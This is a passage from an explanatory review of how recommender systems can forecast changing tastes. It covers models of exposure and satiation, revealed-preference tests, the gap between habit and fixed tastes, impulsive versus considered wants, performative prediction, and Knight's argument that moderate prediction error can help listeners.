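The sign is plus after a pleasant surprise and minus after a disappointment. (The paper's printed formula subtracts in the opposite order, but its explanation and simulations treat better-than-expected content as a pleasant surprise.) If the listener is used to pop singles that score 0.73, the album's 0.18 is a disappointment, and the surprise is arctan(−0.55) = −0.50. Her taste moves about 5 per cent of the way towards (−0.1, −0.9), to 0.85 for pop and 0.05 for jazz, so the disappointing jazz album has, oddly, made her like pop less too.

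The third is for hedonic adaptation, the tendency of happiness to return to its usual level after good or bad events. Taste drifts back to a fixed baseline, whatever the service plays:

new taste = old taste + γ × (baseline − old taste)

If her baseline is 0.7 for pop and 0.3 for jazz, one step takes her to 0.88 and 0.12.

If the service then plays ten such albums in a row, the rules give very different forecasts from the same history. The figures below are the jazz album's score. For operant conditioning, the latest rating is assumed to make up half of her expectation.

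| Rule | Before | After one album | After ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mere exposure | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Operant conditioning | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Hedonic adaptation | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

Each rule has some experimental support, but the experiments don't determine the size of the steps. In one study that Curmei and colleagues cite, people's ratings of how attractive they found the shapes of made-up products rose by 0.2 points per exposure on a seven-point scale. When the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the gain was only 0.03. In another study, students' happiness with a sticker they had chosen fell by 4.5 points out of 100 in three days. The evidence for operant conditioning comes largely from animals, and Curmei and colleagues acknowledge that the original theory concerned behaviour, not preferences.

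Curmei and colleagues tested the rules only in simulations. When a simulated service always played the item with the highest predicted score, users under the mere exposure rule settled on one item. Under operant conditioning, enthusiasm for an item grew until users' expectations caught up, then collapsed into indifference, and the cycle eventually began again with another item. Curmei and colleagues know of no psychological study that has found such cycles. They suggest looking for them in data from a real service, because their presence or absence would help to decide between the rules.

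The mere exposure rule is the same calculation as the running average that tracks a changing taste, and Curmei and colleagues point out that Sanna Passino and colleagues' averaging step has this form. A tracker uses the formula to update the service's estimate of a listener's taste after she plays jazz, while the mere exposure rule uses it to describe how hearing jazz changes her taste. A good fit to listening records is therefore no evidence that exposure changed anyone's taste.

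The Ex2Vec paper raises two objections to the rule. First, every new liking weakens the old ones, although a person can like both the Beatles and the Rolling Stones. In the example, ten jazz albums cut the score of the listener's favourite pop single from 0.73 to 0.37. Second, the rule leaves out satiation. Each time the service plays the album, her taste moves closer to it, so her predicted liking for it never falls.

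Ex2Vec avoids both problems by changing only the distance between the user and the song she played. But this means that ten plays of one jazz track leave her exactly as far from every other jazz track as before, so the model can't represent someone acquiring a taste for jazz. Sguerra and colleagues list this as a limitation, and it is a serious one for predicting what a person will come to want.

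### Fifty comics in two orders

Listening records can't show whether repetition changed anyone's enjoyment, because people who repeat a song differ from people who don't. In *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, Leqi, Zhou and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised experiment instead. Bandit algorithms choose repeatedly among a few options and learn from the reward each one brings. The classic versions assume an option's average reward stays the same, which in a recommender means the user's liking for it never changes.

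Participants recruited online read 50 comics, ten from each of five series, and rated their enjoyment of each comic on a nine-point scale. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of two orders. The alternating group read one comic from each series before returning to the first, while the blocked group read all ten comics from one series before starting the next. Both groups read the same comics, in the same sequence within each series. The analysis covered 40 people in the alternating group and 38 in the blocked group. The task took less than 30 minutes.

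If enjoyment of each series were fixed, the two groups should have rated it about the same on average. The table shows how much higher the average rating was in the alternating order. Heavy readers are people who read comics every day.

| Series | All readers | Heavy readers | Light readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal political | 0.57 | −0.66 | 1.48 |
| Conservative political | 0.45 | −0.69 | 1.27 |
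| Family | 0.29 | −0.39 | 0.78 |
| Gag | 0.13 | −0.56 | 0.64 |
| Office | 0.05 | −0.65 | 0.55 |

Across all readers, the differences for the two political series and the family series were statistically significant at the study's 10 per cent threshold. For every series, light readers preferred the alternating order and heavy readers preferred the blocks. Leqi and colleagues suggest that light readers may still be exploring what they like, or that the two kinds of reader may tire at different rates. Either way, a single satiation curve for everyone would wrongly predict which order one of the groups prefers.

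The groups were small, however, with only 17 heavy readers in one order and 16 in the other. The agreement across five series is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people rated all five. If the heavy readers who got the blocks happened to rate generously, all five differences would be negative.

By a rough calculation from the reported ranges of total scores, participants' average ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. With 17 and 16 heavy readers in the two groups, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.38 points between them, and the actual gap, averaged over the five series, was 0.59. For light readers, the typical chance gap is 0.33 and the actual gap was 0.94. So the evidence that light readers enjoyed variety is fairly good, but the heavy readers' preference for repetition could easily be due to chance differences between the groups.

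The study's most quoted result, the 0.57 points for liberal political comics, has a reported 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.30 to 0.84. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation resampled the ratings at each step separately, as though one person's ten ratings of a series had come from ten different people. The reported p-value, below 0.001, also looks too small for groups of this size.

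Even a solid difference would not necessarily mean that people had tired of a particular series. In the block order, each series was shown in one stretch of the session, so readers may have rated a late series lower because they were tired of comics in general. Leqi and colleagues note that few people read 50 comics in one sitting.

It is also unclear whether the ratings measure preference. A reader who gives her tenth political cartoon in a row a 4 may be only temporarily tired of the series, and may still choose it over the others the next morning. The experiment had no later session to test this. Its closing survey suggests that people can enjoy a selection more without feeling that it reflects their preferences better. Another 74 participants chose their own comics, and 81 per cent of them felt that the selection had captured their preferences well. An algorithm that tried every series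 and then stuck with the best one earned slightly higher total ratings, 324 against 319, but 77 per cent of its readers said the same. These differences are too small to prove much.

### Planning around boredom

Some newer bandit algorithms have satiation built in. In "rotting bandits", the reward from an option falls each time the algorithm picks it. In "recharging bandits", the reward depends on how long ago the algorithm last picked the option, so a song becomes enjoyable again after a break. "Rebounding bandits", from an earlier paper by Leqi and colleagues, combine the two ideas. Each play adds to the user's boredom, which fades by a constant proportion at every step and is also subject to random variation. The algorithm has to learn the rates from the user's responses.

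With a satiation model, a service can plan several steps ahead. If a favourite song loses a third of its appeal when played twice in a row and recovers within a week, the service can play something else for six days and then bring it back. The model only predicts when people will enjoy what they already like, so it can't predict whether a listener who has tired of one pop song is more likely to turn to another pop song, to jazz or to a podcast.

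## What can past choices not reveal about future wants?

A forecasting model trained on past choices can use only what those choices reveal. For example, economists can test precisely whether a single set of unchanging preferences could have produced all of a person's past choices.

Suppose a listener spends £100 a year on concert tickets. In the first year, a pop ticket costs £20 and a jazz ticket £10. In the second year, the prices swap.

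| | Cost of 4 pop and 2 jazz | Cost of 2 pop and 4 jazz | What she bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | £100 | £80 | 4 pop and 2 jazz |
| Year 2 | £80 | £100 | 2 pop and 4 jazz |

In year 1 she could have bought the mostly jazz mix and kept £20, so her choice reveals that she preferred the mostly pop mix. In year 2 she could have bought the mostly pop mix and kept £20, but she chose the mostly jazz mix. If she always prefers more tickets to fewer, no fixed ranking fits both years, so either her tastes changed or she made a mistake. She can only have made a mistake if she has preferences apart from her choices. The view that preferences are just patterns in choice rules out such a mistake, but *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) argues against that view.

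Many real changes in taste produce no contradiction between choices. If her budget had doubled to £200 in year 2, she might have bought four pop tickets and eight jazz tickets. That mix would have cost £160 at year 1 prices, which was more than her £100 budget that year. Her year 1 choice therefore doesn't show how she ranked that mix then.

### The smallest change in taste that fits

Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015), in *Prices versus preferences*, developed a way to calculate how far tastes must have moved to explain a set of purchases. They assume that the taste for only one good changed. A person's utility, a measure of how much she values what she buys, is then:

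utility in period t = v(everything she buys) + α(t) × quantity of the changing good

The function v stays the same throughout. The number α(t) is zero in the first period and rises or falls as she comes to value the good more or less. A rise in α affects her choices the way a discount on the good would, and a fall affects them the way a tax would.

Suppose only the listener's taste for jazz changed. If jazz tickets had effectively cost her £10 in year 2 instead of £20, both mixes would have cost £60. At any lower effective price, the mostly pop mix would have cost more than the one she bought, and the contradiction would disappear. Her choices therefore make sense if the amount she would pay for a jazz ticket rose by slightly more than £10. But they make just as much sense if her taste for jazz stayed the same and the amount she would pay for a pop ticket fell by slightly more than £10, so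 her purchases don't show which taste changed.

For longer records, a computer finds the set of α values that removes every contradiction and has the smallest sum of squares. Since α is in units of utility, that set does not always give the smallest change in pounds.

Adams and colleagues applied the method to smoking in Britain, using household spending surveys from every second year between 1980 and 2000. They studied people who were 25 to 35 in 1980 and divided them by whether they had stayed at school past the minimum leaving age. Tobacco became much more expensive relative to other goods over the period, so people might have bought less of it even if their tastes had stayed the same. Rising incomes could hide contradictions, so the researchers estimated what people would have bought with a budget just large enough to repeat their previous purchases.

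Price rises alone could not explain the behaviour of any group. Tastes moved further from tobacco among the more educated, and the gap between education levels was statistically significant for light and moderate smokers but not for heavy ones. Among heavy smokers who also drank heavily, the amount people would pay for tobacco barely changed at either level of education. New information may explain part of the pattern, though Adams and colleagues did not formally test this. Between 1984 and 1996, the share of people who believed that smoking causes heart disease rose from 45.2 to 83.3 per cent among the more educated and from 39.8 to 72.4 per cent among the less educated.

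The true changes may be larger than these minimum estimates. People who have stopped buying tobacco may be indifferent to it or may have come to hate it, but they spend nothing on it either way. The survey also covered different households each time, so the researchers compared people at the same rank in tobacco spending, assuming that changes in taste never reorder people within an education group. If a heavy smoker quit while a light smoker began smoking heavily, the method could miss both changes.

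The method explains past changes but does not forecast future ones, because it fits a value of α to each year's purchases and has no rule for predicting the next year's value. Adams and colleagues also proved that a changing taste for one good can explain any record of prices and purchases, provided the quantity of that good differs in every period. Some value of α would have fitted whatever smokers bought in 2002, so the theory gave no reason in 2000 to expect one quantity over another.

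### Stable tastes and accumulated experience

Stigler and Becker (1977) argue in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* that economists can explain behavior without assuming that tastes change. In their account, a listener wants to appreciate music rather than to have records or concerts for their own sake, and she produces that appreciation from her time and listening skill. Listening builds this skill, which they call consumption capital.

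Suppose an hour of the listener's time is worth £12. As a beginner, she gets one unit of appreciation from an hour of jazz, so that unit costs her £12. After a year of practice, she gets three units from an hour, at £4 each. She consumes more appreciation because it has become cheaper, while her underlying tastes stay the same. Some of her early listening is an investment, because it lowers the cost of later enjoyment.

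Heroin works the other way in this theory. Users want euphoria, and each dose makes future euphoria harder to produce. If a user's demand for euphoria hardly falls as it becomes harder to produce, she takes more and more heroin while getting less euphoria from it. The theory makes the testable prediction that a tax on a harmful addiction should reduce addicts' use only a little, while raising the price of a beneficial one, such as music, should reduce its use a lot.

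Stigler and Becker acknowledge that nobody can prove their thesis directly, and ask readers to judge it by how useful its explanations are. One reply is that the thesis is too easy to protect, because whenever behaviour changes for no visible reason, an economist can suppose that some unobserved stock of skill or experience has changed. That supposition may be as arbitrary as supposing a change in taste. Heroin also acts directly on the brain, so it would be surprising if it altered the cost of euphoria without changing anything the user wants. Bradley (2008), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, compares a model in which only a person's information can change, a second in which her prior beliefs can change too, and a third in which her fundamental desires can also change. The third model doesn't require fundamental desires to change, so it can still attribute a particular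 change in preference to new information.

The dispute over whether listening to jazz changes the listener's taste or her skill matters less than it seems for predicting what she will play, because both sides can accept that listening to jazz now makes her more likely to listen to it later. But her listening history may not show whether it has this effect.

### Two worlds with the same records

Imagine a service that offers every listener a jazz track in each of two periods and records whether she plays or skips it.

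In a world of fixed tastes, half of the listeners have a 0.9 chance of playing the track each time, and the other half have a 0.1 chance, regardless of what they have heard. The share who play it both times is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41.

In a world of habit, all listeners start out the same, with a chance of 0.5. Anyone who plays the first track then has a 0.82 chance of playing the second, and anyone who skips it has a 0.18 chance. The share who play both is 0.5 × 0.82, which is also 0.41. The other figures match too:

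| | Play, play | Play, skip | Skip, play | Skip, skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tastes | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Habit | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.41 |

Now suppose the service makes everyone play jazz in the first period. With fixed tastes, half of the listeners still have a 0.9 chance of playing the second track and half have a 0.1 chance, so 50 per cent play it. With habit, 82 per cent do. Data on the two original periods cannot show which result to expect, even with a billion listeners.

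The ambiguity does not make forecasts wrong as long as the service does not intervene in what listeners play. In both worlds, someone who has just played jazz has an 82 per cent chance of playing it again, so either model forecasts correctly. The models differ only in the effects they predict for an intervention.

A third period would separate these two worlds. The share of listeners who play jazz three times in a row is 36.5 per cent with fixed tastes and 33.6 per cent with habit. But other pairs of worlds match at every length. The standard example is the Pólya urn, a model from probability theory. Each listener has an urn containing one jazz ball and one pop ball. She draws a ball at random, plays that kind of music, and returns the ball together with another of the same kind. Jazz therefore makes more jazz likely. After k jazz plays in n draws, the chance that the next play is jazz is:

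(k + 1) / (n + 2)

Suppose instead that each listener has a fixed chance of playing jazz, and that every chance from 0 to 1 is equally common. Among listeners who have played jazz k times out of n, the average chance that the next play is jazz is also (k + 1) / (n + 2), so every history is as common in this population as it is with the urns. But if a service first made everyone play jazz ten times, the chance that the next play is jazz would be 11/12, or 92 per cent, with the urns and would average 50 per cent with fixed tastes.

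In the urn model, luck in the first few draws largely determines where a listener's share of jazz settles. From then on, she behaves like someone who has always had that taste, so following her for another 20 years doesn't help show whether early luck formed it.

### Habit, difference and drift

Economists call the effect of past behaviour on present behaviour state dependence. *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981) distinguishes it from lasting differences between people that produce the same statistical pattern. For example, someone who worked last year is more likely to work this year. This may be because working changed her prospects or wishes, because she was always more likely to work, or both.

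Heckman is more optimistic about long records than the Pólya urn would justify, because his urn for state dependence adds balls after only one of the two results. If a listener's urn gains a jazz ball whenever she plays jazz but nothing when she plays pop, she tends to play more jazz over time, and the order of her choices matters. If the urn starts with one ball of each kind, the chance that she plays jazz then pop is 1/6, while the chance that she plays pop then jazz is 1/4. With fixed tastes, the two orders would be equally likely. Heckman suggests following each person long enough to see whether her chances differ between stages of life, or allowing each person her own baseline when estimating the effect of past behaviour.

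But tastes can also drift for reasons unrelated to past choices, so evidence against fixed tastes is not yet evidence for habit. Heckman represents this drift with an urn whose contents change at random, whatever the person draws. In an extreme version, half of the listeners begin in a jazz phase, in which they play every jazz track, and half begin in a pop phase, in which they skip every jazz track. Between periods, 18 per cent switch phase regardless of what they heard. Records of any length then match those of the habit world exactly, but making everyone play jazz in the first period would not change what they play in the second.

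To estimate how past choices affect later ones, researchers have to make assumptions about how the unobserved part of a person changes. Heckman made such assumptions to study married women's employment records. Among women past their childbearing years, past work had an important effect on present work, even after he allowed for quite general differences between women. Among younger women the effect was weak. Methods that handled the differences badly greatly overstated the effect. Even a correct estimate would not show that working had changed what the women wanted, because Heckman's definition of this effect, which he calls state dependence, also covers changes in wages and other circumstances.

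### What people do and what they want

So far, each choice has counted as an accurate sign of what the person wanted at the time. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes what goes wrong when choices are not accurate signs. Its example is a smart pantry that learns a household's preferences from what the household eats. The owner can't resist Doritos, so she used to keep only a few small bags in the house. The pantry records that she eats every bag it buys and orders larger ones. Its predictions of what she will eat are excellent, but she ends up eating far more Doritos than she wants to.

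Inferring a state of mind from behaviour alone is an inversion problem. Sonar involves a similar inference, since the time a sound takes to return reveals how far away an object is only to someone who knows how sound travels in water. More echoes don't replace that knowledge, and more data on eating would only improve the pantry's predictions of eating. *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) states the usual assumption behind recommenders, which is that people's errors average out to zero once the system accounts for who is choosing and what the options are. That holds for random slips but not for a consistent error such as a weakness for Doritos.

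An audit of Facebook cited by Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues found that the news feed ranked posts by Black friends lower than posts by white friends for white American users, and did the reverse for Black users. But when researchers asked which posts they wanted to see, users valued the two groups' posts equally. The likely cause is that people scroll through a feed quickly and automatically. Facebook's suggestions of new friends, which people consider more carefully, did not show the pattern.

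Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, turn the conflict between impulses and considered wants into a mathematical model. A user looks at a series of posts or videos. Each one has a chance p of hooking her impulsive side, in which case she moves on to the next without thinking. Otherwise her considered side decides whether to stay. After each item, there is a chance q that her considered side still wants more. While it does, an item is worth v to her on average, and each item costs her W, the value of what she could be doing instead. Once she has had enough, further items cost W and are worth nothing. If she visits at all, the averages for a session are:

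items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value to her = (v − W)/(1 − q) − p × W/(1 − p)

Her considered side also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and it does so only if the expected net value is not negative. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the results are:

| Chance that an item hooks her (p) | Items viewed | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
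| 0.83 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0, because she stays away | 0 |

A service that observes only session length would see steady improvement as it made its content harder to put down, until the user suddenly quit. A forecast based on that trend would give continued use its highest probability just before she left. Long sessions can also be a sign that the user is benefiting. If the service instead kept p at 0 and raised q to 0.9 with content that stays interesting for longer, she would view ten items and get a net value of 10.

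Not everyone accepts the model's assumption that a person's considered side is who they really are. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise the idea that a rational agent with consistent preferences lies behind a person's inconsistent choices. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, who use "true preferences" to mean what people would choose if they deliberated more, doubt that anyone could measure these preferences or even say exactly what they are.

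Even a perfect account of what someone wants after careful thought would describe only what she wants now. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues define their target as what a person would choose after careful thought, given all the information available at the time. They say that such a choice can be right even if her preferences later change. For example, a pop fan who has thought hard about music and still wants only pop may love jazz in two years.

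### Wants that leave no trace

If a service has never offered someone jazz, a recommender can use the choices of similar users to predict whether she would like it, but only if the service has offered jazz to some of them. A service that shows pop fans only pop has no record of how any of them respond to jazz. A model can still predict their responses, but those predictions come from the model's assumptions.

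People also tend to explore too little, according to *The Inversion Problem*, so their past choices understate how much they like variety. An algorithm that assumes those choices fully reflect their preferences will offer them more of what they already know. Some recommenders correct for this by making their suggestions as varied as the user's past choices, but the suggestions will still be too narrow if those choices were.

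People may not know how much they would like something they have never tried. *Preference Discovery*, an economics paper, focuses on which preferences people ever learn about, whereas earlier work studied how people revise their estimates of what they like. Research Features, a science magazine, describes an experiment on this kind of learning, in which participants chose 50 times among four styles of music and rated each piece after hearing it. Half chose among familiar styles such as blues and jazz, and the other half among traditional music from Africa, Europe, America and Asia. The researchers hypothesized that people already have preferences among unfamiliar styles and have to discover them by listening.

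If someone plays more African music as a listening session goes on, the music may be changing her taste, or she may be discovering a taste she already had. The same listening history fits both explanations, but they lead to different forecasts. If each play strengthens her taste, it could keep growing. If she is discovering her taste, more plays should make little difference to it once she knows what she likes.

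Records of past choices are least informative about wants for things that don't exist yet. Listening logs from 1995, for example, contain no podcasts. A forecaster at the time could have noted who listened to talk radio on long commutes, but to predict demand for podcasts, she would have needed to imagine them first and assume that people would want them for the same reasons they wanted radio.

### Randomised exposure

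To test whether hearing jazz builds a taste for it or whether listeners' tastes are fixed, a service could randomly choose which listeners hear jazz first. Random choice makes the two groups similar in other respects, so a later difference between them shows the effect of hearing jazz first. Experiments on real recommenders use the same logic. Random exposure also produces some data on items that the service would otherwise never have shown.

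The number of listeners a test needs depends on the size of the effect. A few dozen in each group would be enough to tell 50 per cent from 82 per cent. If one play raised the chance of choosing jazz later from 1.0 to 1.1 per cent, the test would need about 160,000 listeners in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

An experiment of this kind measures averages across many people but reveals little about any one of them. If a service picked 1 per cent of tracks at random for someone who plays 20 a day, she would hear 73 random tracks a year, too few to cover most of the more than 4,000 genres in Spotify's classification. The experiment also measures only the effect of the exposure it provides. The effect of one jazz track doesn't reveal the effect of two years of steering towards jazz. To measure that, the service would have to treat the two groups differently for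 two years. Users may skip random tracks or leave the service, and a track that plays in the background may have less effect than one the listener chose.

### Surveys and return visits

Surveys can measure considered wants more directly than clicks. In the model of impulsive and considered users, a service could ask people how many items they had wanted to view and compare the answers with how many they viewed. If someone wanted five and viewed nine, the extra four imply that p is 0.8. A service could also ask how satisfied people were after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction first rises with length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and hard to stop viewing.

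Services can't survey everyone about everything. *The Inversion Problem* proposes using a small survey to learn how behaviour relates to wants, then applying that relationship to a much larger log of behaviour. If a survey shows that 50-year-olds regret eating a lot of Doritos and teenage athletes mostly don't, a service can treat the two groups differently without questioning each customer. This assumes that the relationship between wants and behaviour stays the same, which is least reliable when preferences are changing. A survey of people who regret their snacks this year may not apply to the same people next year.

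A survey answer can also reflect misunderstanding or a lack of thought. To check whether a choice reflects considered judgment, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues suggest giving a random sample of people more information and suggestions, then seeing how many change their minds. People who had already thought the matter through should change less. Clearer information can also change what people do. In one analysis, 47 per cent of people who received a court summons for a minor offence in New York failed to appear, which could look like a decision to stay away. A clearer form reduced failures to appear by 7 percentage points.

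Return visits can show value that session length does not, because people often think more about whether to open an app than about whether to watch one more video. Suppose the value of what users could otherwise be doing, W, is spread evenly between 0.5 and 2, with v at 2 and q at 0.8 as before. If p is 0, everyone visits and views five items on average. If the service raises p to 0.8, the average session among visitors grows to nine items, but only 41 per cent of users still come. Average viewing across all users, including those who stay away, falls from 5 items to 3.7, so a service that measured only session length would mistake the change for a success.

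Return visits are an imperfect measure of how much people value a service. People also come back out of habit, because they get a notification, or because a friend sends a link that they open without having planned to visit. They may stop coming because a new job leaves them less time, even if they like the service as much as ever. And visits often fall only after a person's preferences or circumstances have changed, so they are more useful for tracking changes than for forecasting them.

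Changing a service's design can provide more evidence. If many users leave when a reminder suggests a break, the service can infer that impulse was keeping them there. If autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably harder to resist. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan stress that such conclusions depend on the designer's understanding of how reminders and autoplay affect people, which can't come from the data alone.

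### Records of life events

Choices reveal a change in what people want only after it has begun, but some of its causes are visible earlier. A couple expecting a baby in June will probably want a crib in July, whatever they searched for last summer. A service that knew the due date could forecast this before they searched for one. Knowing about the birth also helps explain the change afterwards, since a first child is a more likely reason to start searching for cribs than a slow drift in taste.

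Many events change what people need or can afford more than they change what people like. New parents who stop going to concerts may want to go as much as before, and may return once they can find a babysitter. Researchers would need to ask them, or follow them for years, to tell whether their tastes had changed.

Events also don't reliably predict the direction or size of a change. Only a minority of the planned experiences in the HorizonBench study changed several preferences substantially, and moving to another state had little effect on Spotify users' musical taste. People also choose many life events partly because of what they already want. Someone who moves to New Orleans and then listens to more jazz may have moved there because they already liked it.

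Most services know little about their users' lives, and many users would prefer to keep it that way. A service that guesses from purchases that a user is pregnant still relies on behaviour that has already changed. If it asks users to report events, those who answer may differ from those who don't, and nobody can report an illness or a new friendship before it happens.

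## Do recommenders create the changes they appear to predict?

A recommender influences the behaviour it later learns from. It shows a user items it predicts she will like, she chooses from them, and the service records her choice as a sign that she likes such items. When the service retrains its model on these records, the model predicts that she will like similar items, and the service shows her more of them.

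This loop can make a prediction come true without changing what the user wants. A listener whose home screen is full of jazz may play more of it only because it is easy to find. But hearing it so often may also give her a taste for it. That would be an induced preference shift, a change in preference that the recommender causes. Her play counts could look the same whether or not her taste had changed.

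### Predictions that change what they predict

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a mathematical theory of predictions that influence their own outcomes, which they call performative. In one of their examples, a bank predicts that a customer is likely to default on a loan and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

A music service could do something similar. Suppose it features jazz on a listener's home screen whenever it predicts at least a 50 per cent chance that she will play some next week. For simplicity, assume all listeners are alike.

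| Prediction | What the service does | Listeners who play jazz |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | Features jazz | 70% |
| 10% | Doesn't feature jazz | 10% |

Both predictions are perfectly accurate, although they differ by 60 percentage points. A service that starts with either one will collect records that match it.

In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which don't affect events, from public ones, which can. The service could discover its own influence by keeping some of its predictions private, which here means not acting on them. If it predicts a 70 per cent chance that each listener will play jazz, but leaves the feature off for a random 1 per cent of listeners, only 10 per cent of that group will play jazz. The prediction was accurate for the others only because the service acted on it.

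Influence can also look like preference drift. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this feedback with a biased coin, and the same formula works for a music service where half the listeners lean towards jazz and half towards pop. Without the service's influence, 70 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second would choose a jazz track. But for every 10 points the service's prediction is above or below 50 per cent, the actual share choosing jazz moves 2 points in the same direction.

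The service first predicts that 70 per cent of the jazz group will choose jazz, and 74 per cent do. It retrains and predicts 74, and the result is 74.8. The next round gives 74.96, and the figures settle at 75. The service is causing the whole change, although its model appears to be tracking a change in taste. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes two repeating steps, in which a service fits its model and the data then shift in response.

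At 75 per cent, retraining no longer changes the model. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. They prove that retraining reaches a stable model if people respond weakly enough to the predictions and the measure of error meets certain conditions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, compare stable models to echo chambers because the data a stable model produces never contradict it.

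An exaggerated model would be more accurate than the stable one. If the service predicted 83.3 per cent for the jazz group and 16.7 per cent for the pop group, the true figures would become 76.7 and 23.3 per cent. The predictions would be too extreme, but the average squared error would fall from 0.188 to 0.183 because people's choices would be easier to predict. On the data the service already has, the exaggerated model has a higher error, 0.194, because it changes people's choices only after the service starts using it.

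Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways a service can predict well. It can learn what people currently do, or it can steer them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. High accuracy alone doesn't show which the service has done.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that an algorithm can efficiently find predictions that are accurate on average, however people respond to them. For example, about 70 per cent of the listeners it gives a 70 per cent chance of playing jazz will play it. Economists once doubted that public predictions could be accurate, and Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that people would react to an economic forecast and so make it wrong.

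But such predictions may be of little use. Suppose a service predicts a 50 per cent chance that each listener will play jazz, gives everyone an even mix of jazz and pop, and turns out to be right. Its predictions explain none of the differences between listeners. If it had predicted 90 per cent for half of them and 10 per cent for the rest, and filled their home screens to match, those predictions might also have come true, with a smaller squared error (0.09 instead of 0.25). Perdomo shows that predictions can pass every test of this kind of reliability and still have the largest error of all the alternatives, when each is tested on the behaviour it would produce.

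These results concern behaviour and don't depend on why it changes. A model can support conclusions about preferences only if it also specifies how exposure changes taste.

### The style that never gets a second chance

Samsun Knight, who teaches at the University of Toronto's business school, published a model of this kind in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in 2026. Knight explains the model through the history of hip-hop in *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*. The genre grew out of parties in the Bronx in the 1970s. Black radio stations avoided it for years, even after its first hit in 1979, and it took two decades to become America's top-selling music.

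Knight imagines a recommender controlling how people discovered music in 1978. It recommends hip-hop to fans of disco and funk, who need to hear an unfamiliar sound several times before they like it. Few respond, so the recommender stops recommending it. Its prediction of low engagement is correct, but the listeners never get the chance to develop a taste for the music.

In the model, a listener's enjoyment of a style rises and then falls as she hears more of it, following the inverted U that psychologists have proposed. Engagement therefore depends on both the quality of the music and how often she has heard music like it, so low engagement may mean that a style is bad or only that it is new to her.

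A short trial can mislead. In an invented example, a listener enjoys disco at 5 points a week. She would enjoy hip-hop at only 2 points a week for the first five weeks, but at 8 points a week after that. Over a four-week trial, hip-hop earns 8 points and disco 20. Over a year, hip-hop would earn 386 points and disco 260. Even a service that knew all these figures would drop hip-hop if it counted only the next four weeks, and it would prefer hip-hop only if it looked more than ten weeks ahead. According to Knight, platforms usually run their tests for weeks or months, while tastes in genres can take years or decades to develop.

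A recommender can also play a favourite too often. Suppose a listener's enjoyment of her favourite style is 10 points when it is fresh, but falls by 0.8 points for every 10 per cent of her listening that it takes up. Another style always gives her 4 points. The recommender treats each style's quality as fixed and plays more of whichever has done better lately. It settles on playing the favourite 75 per cent of the time, where both styles earn 4 points.

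The service now correctly predicts 4 points for each style. Knight calls this a self-confirming equilibrium, because the predictions are accurate as long as the service keeps behaving as it does. If it cut the favourite to 37.5 per cent of her listening, her enjoyment of that style would rise to 7 points and her overall average from 4 to about 5.1. The service never tries this because it treats her boredom as a fixed property of the music. Knight calls this pattern "straddling", because the service alternates between a good item it has overused and a mediocre one (Dolan, 2026, *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*).

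### Why worse predictions can help

Knight found that moderate prediction error can make listeners better off, because mistakes expose them to styles that the service would otherwise have dropped and give them a rest from their favourites.

The hip-hop example shows the first of these benefits. Suppose the service has dropped hip-hop but sometimes plays it for a week by mistake. After five such weeks the listener has learned to like it, and in the sixth the service sees her enjoyment rise to 8 points. From then on it plays hip-hop except when it makes a mistake and plays disco. Leaving boredom aside, her average enjoyment over ten years would be:

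| Weeks in which the service makes a mistake | Average enjoyment per week |
|---|---|
| None | 5.0 |
| 2% | 6.2 |
| 10% | 7.4 |
| 50% (a random choice) | 6.4 |

If the recommender makes no mistakes, she never learns to like hip-hop. If it makes too many, she learns quickly but then spends half her time on music she likes less. Listeners' welfare in Knight's model also rises and then falls as error increases.

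Planning still works better than relying on errors. If the service in the example deliberately played hip-hop for five weeks and then stayed with it, the average would be 7.9. Knight recommends that platforms judge recommendations over longer periods, track how familiar each listener is with a style, and commit to trying more unfamiliar material than short tests would justify.

All of this is theory, and Knight had no data on users. Dolan reports that he proved his results mathematically and checked them with 1,000 simulated trials, in which a recommender that did not distinguish familiarity from quality eventually stopped exploring. The model also assumes that the recommender controls everything people hear. Real listeners hear music from friends, in films and in shops, and hip-hop spread for years without much help from radio. Hearing music outside the service would weaken the trap. If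 the listener in the example heard five weeks of hip-hop elsewhere, the service would detect her new taste the next time it recommended the genre.

*The Shrinking Sweet Spot* (Di Matteo and Sacco, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from another simulation in which listening changes taste. In its model, algorithmic selection reduces the variety of what people listen to only once it passes a sharp threshold. If that were true of real services, an experiment below the threshold would find almost no effect, and researchers could infer little from it about a service above the threshold.

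### Ratings that move towards the prediction

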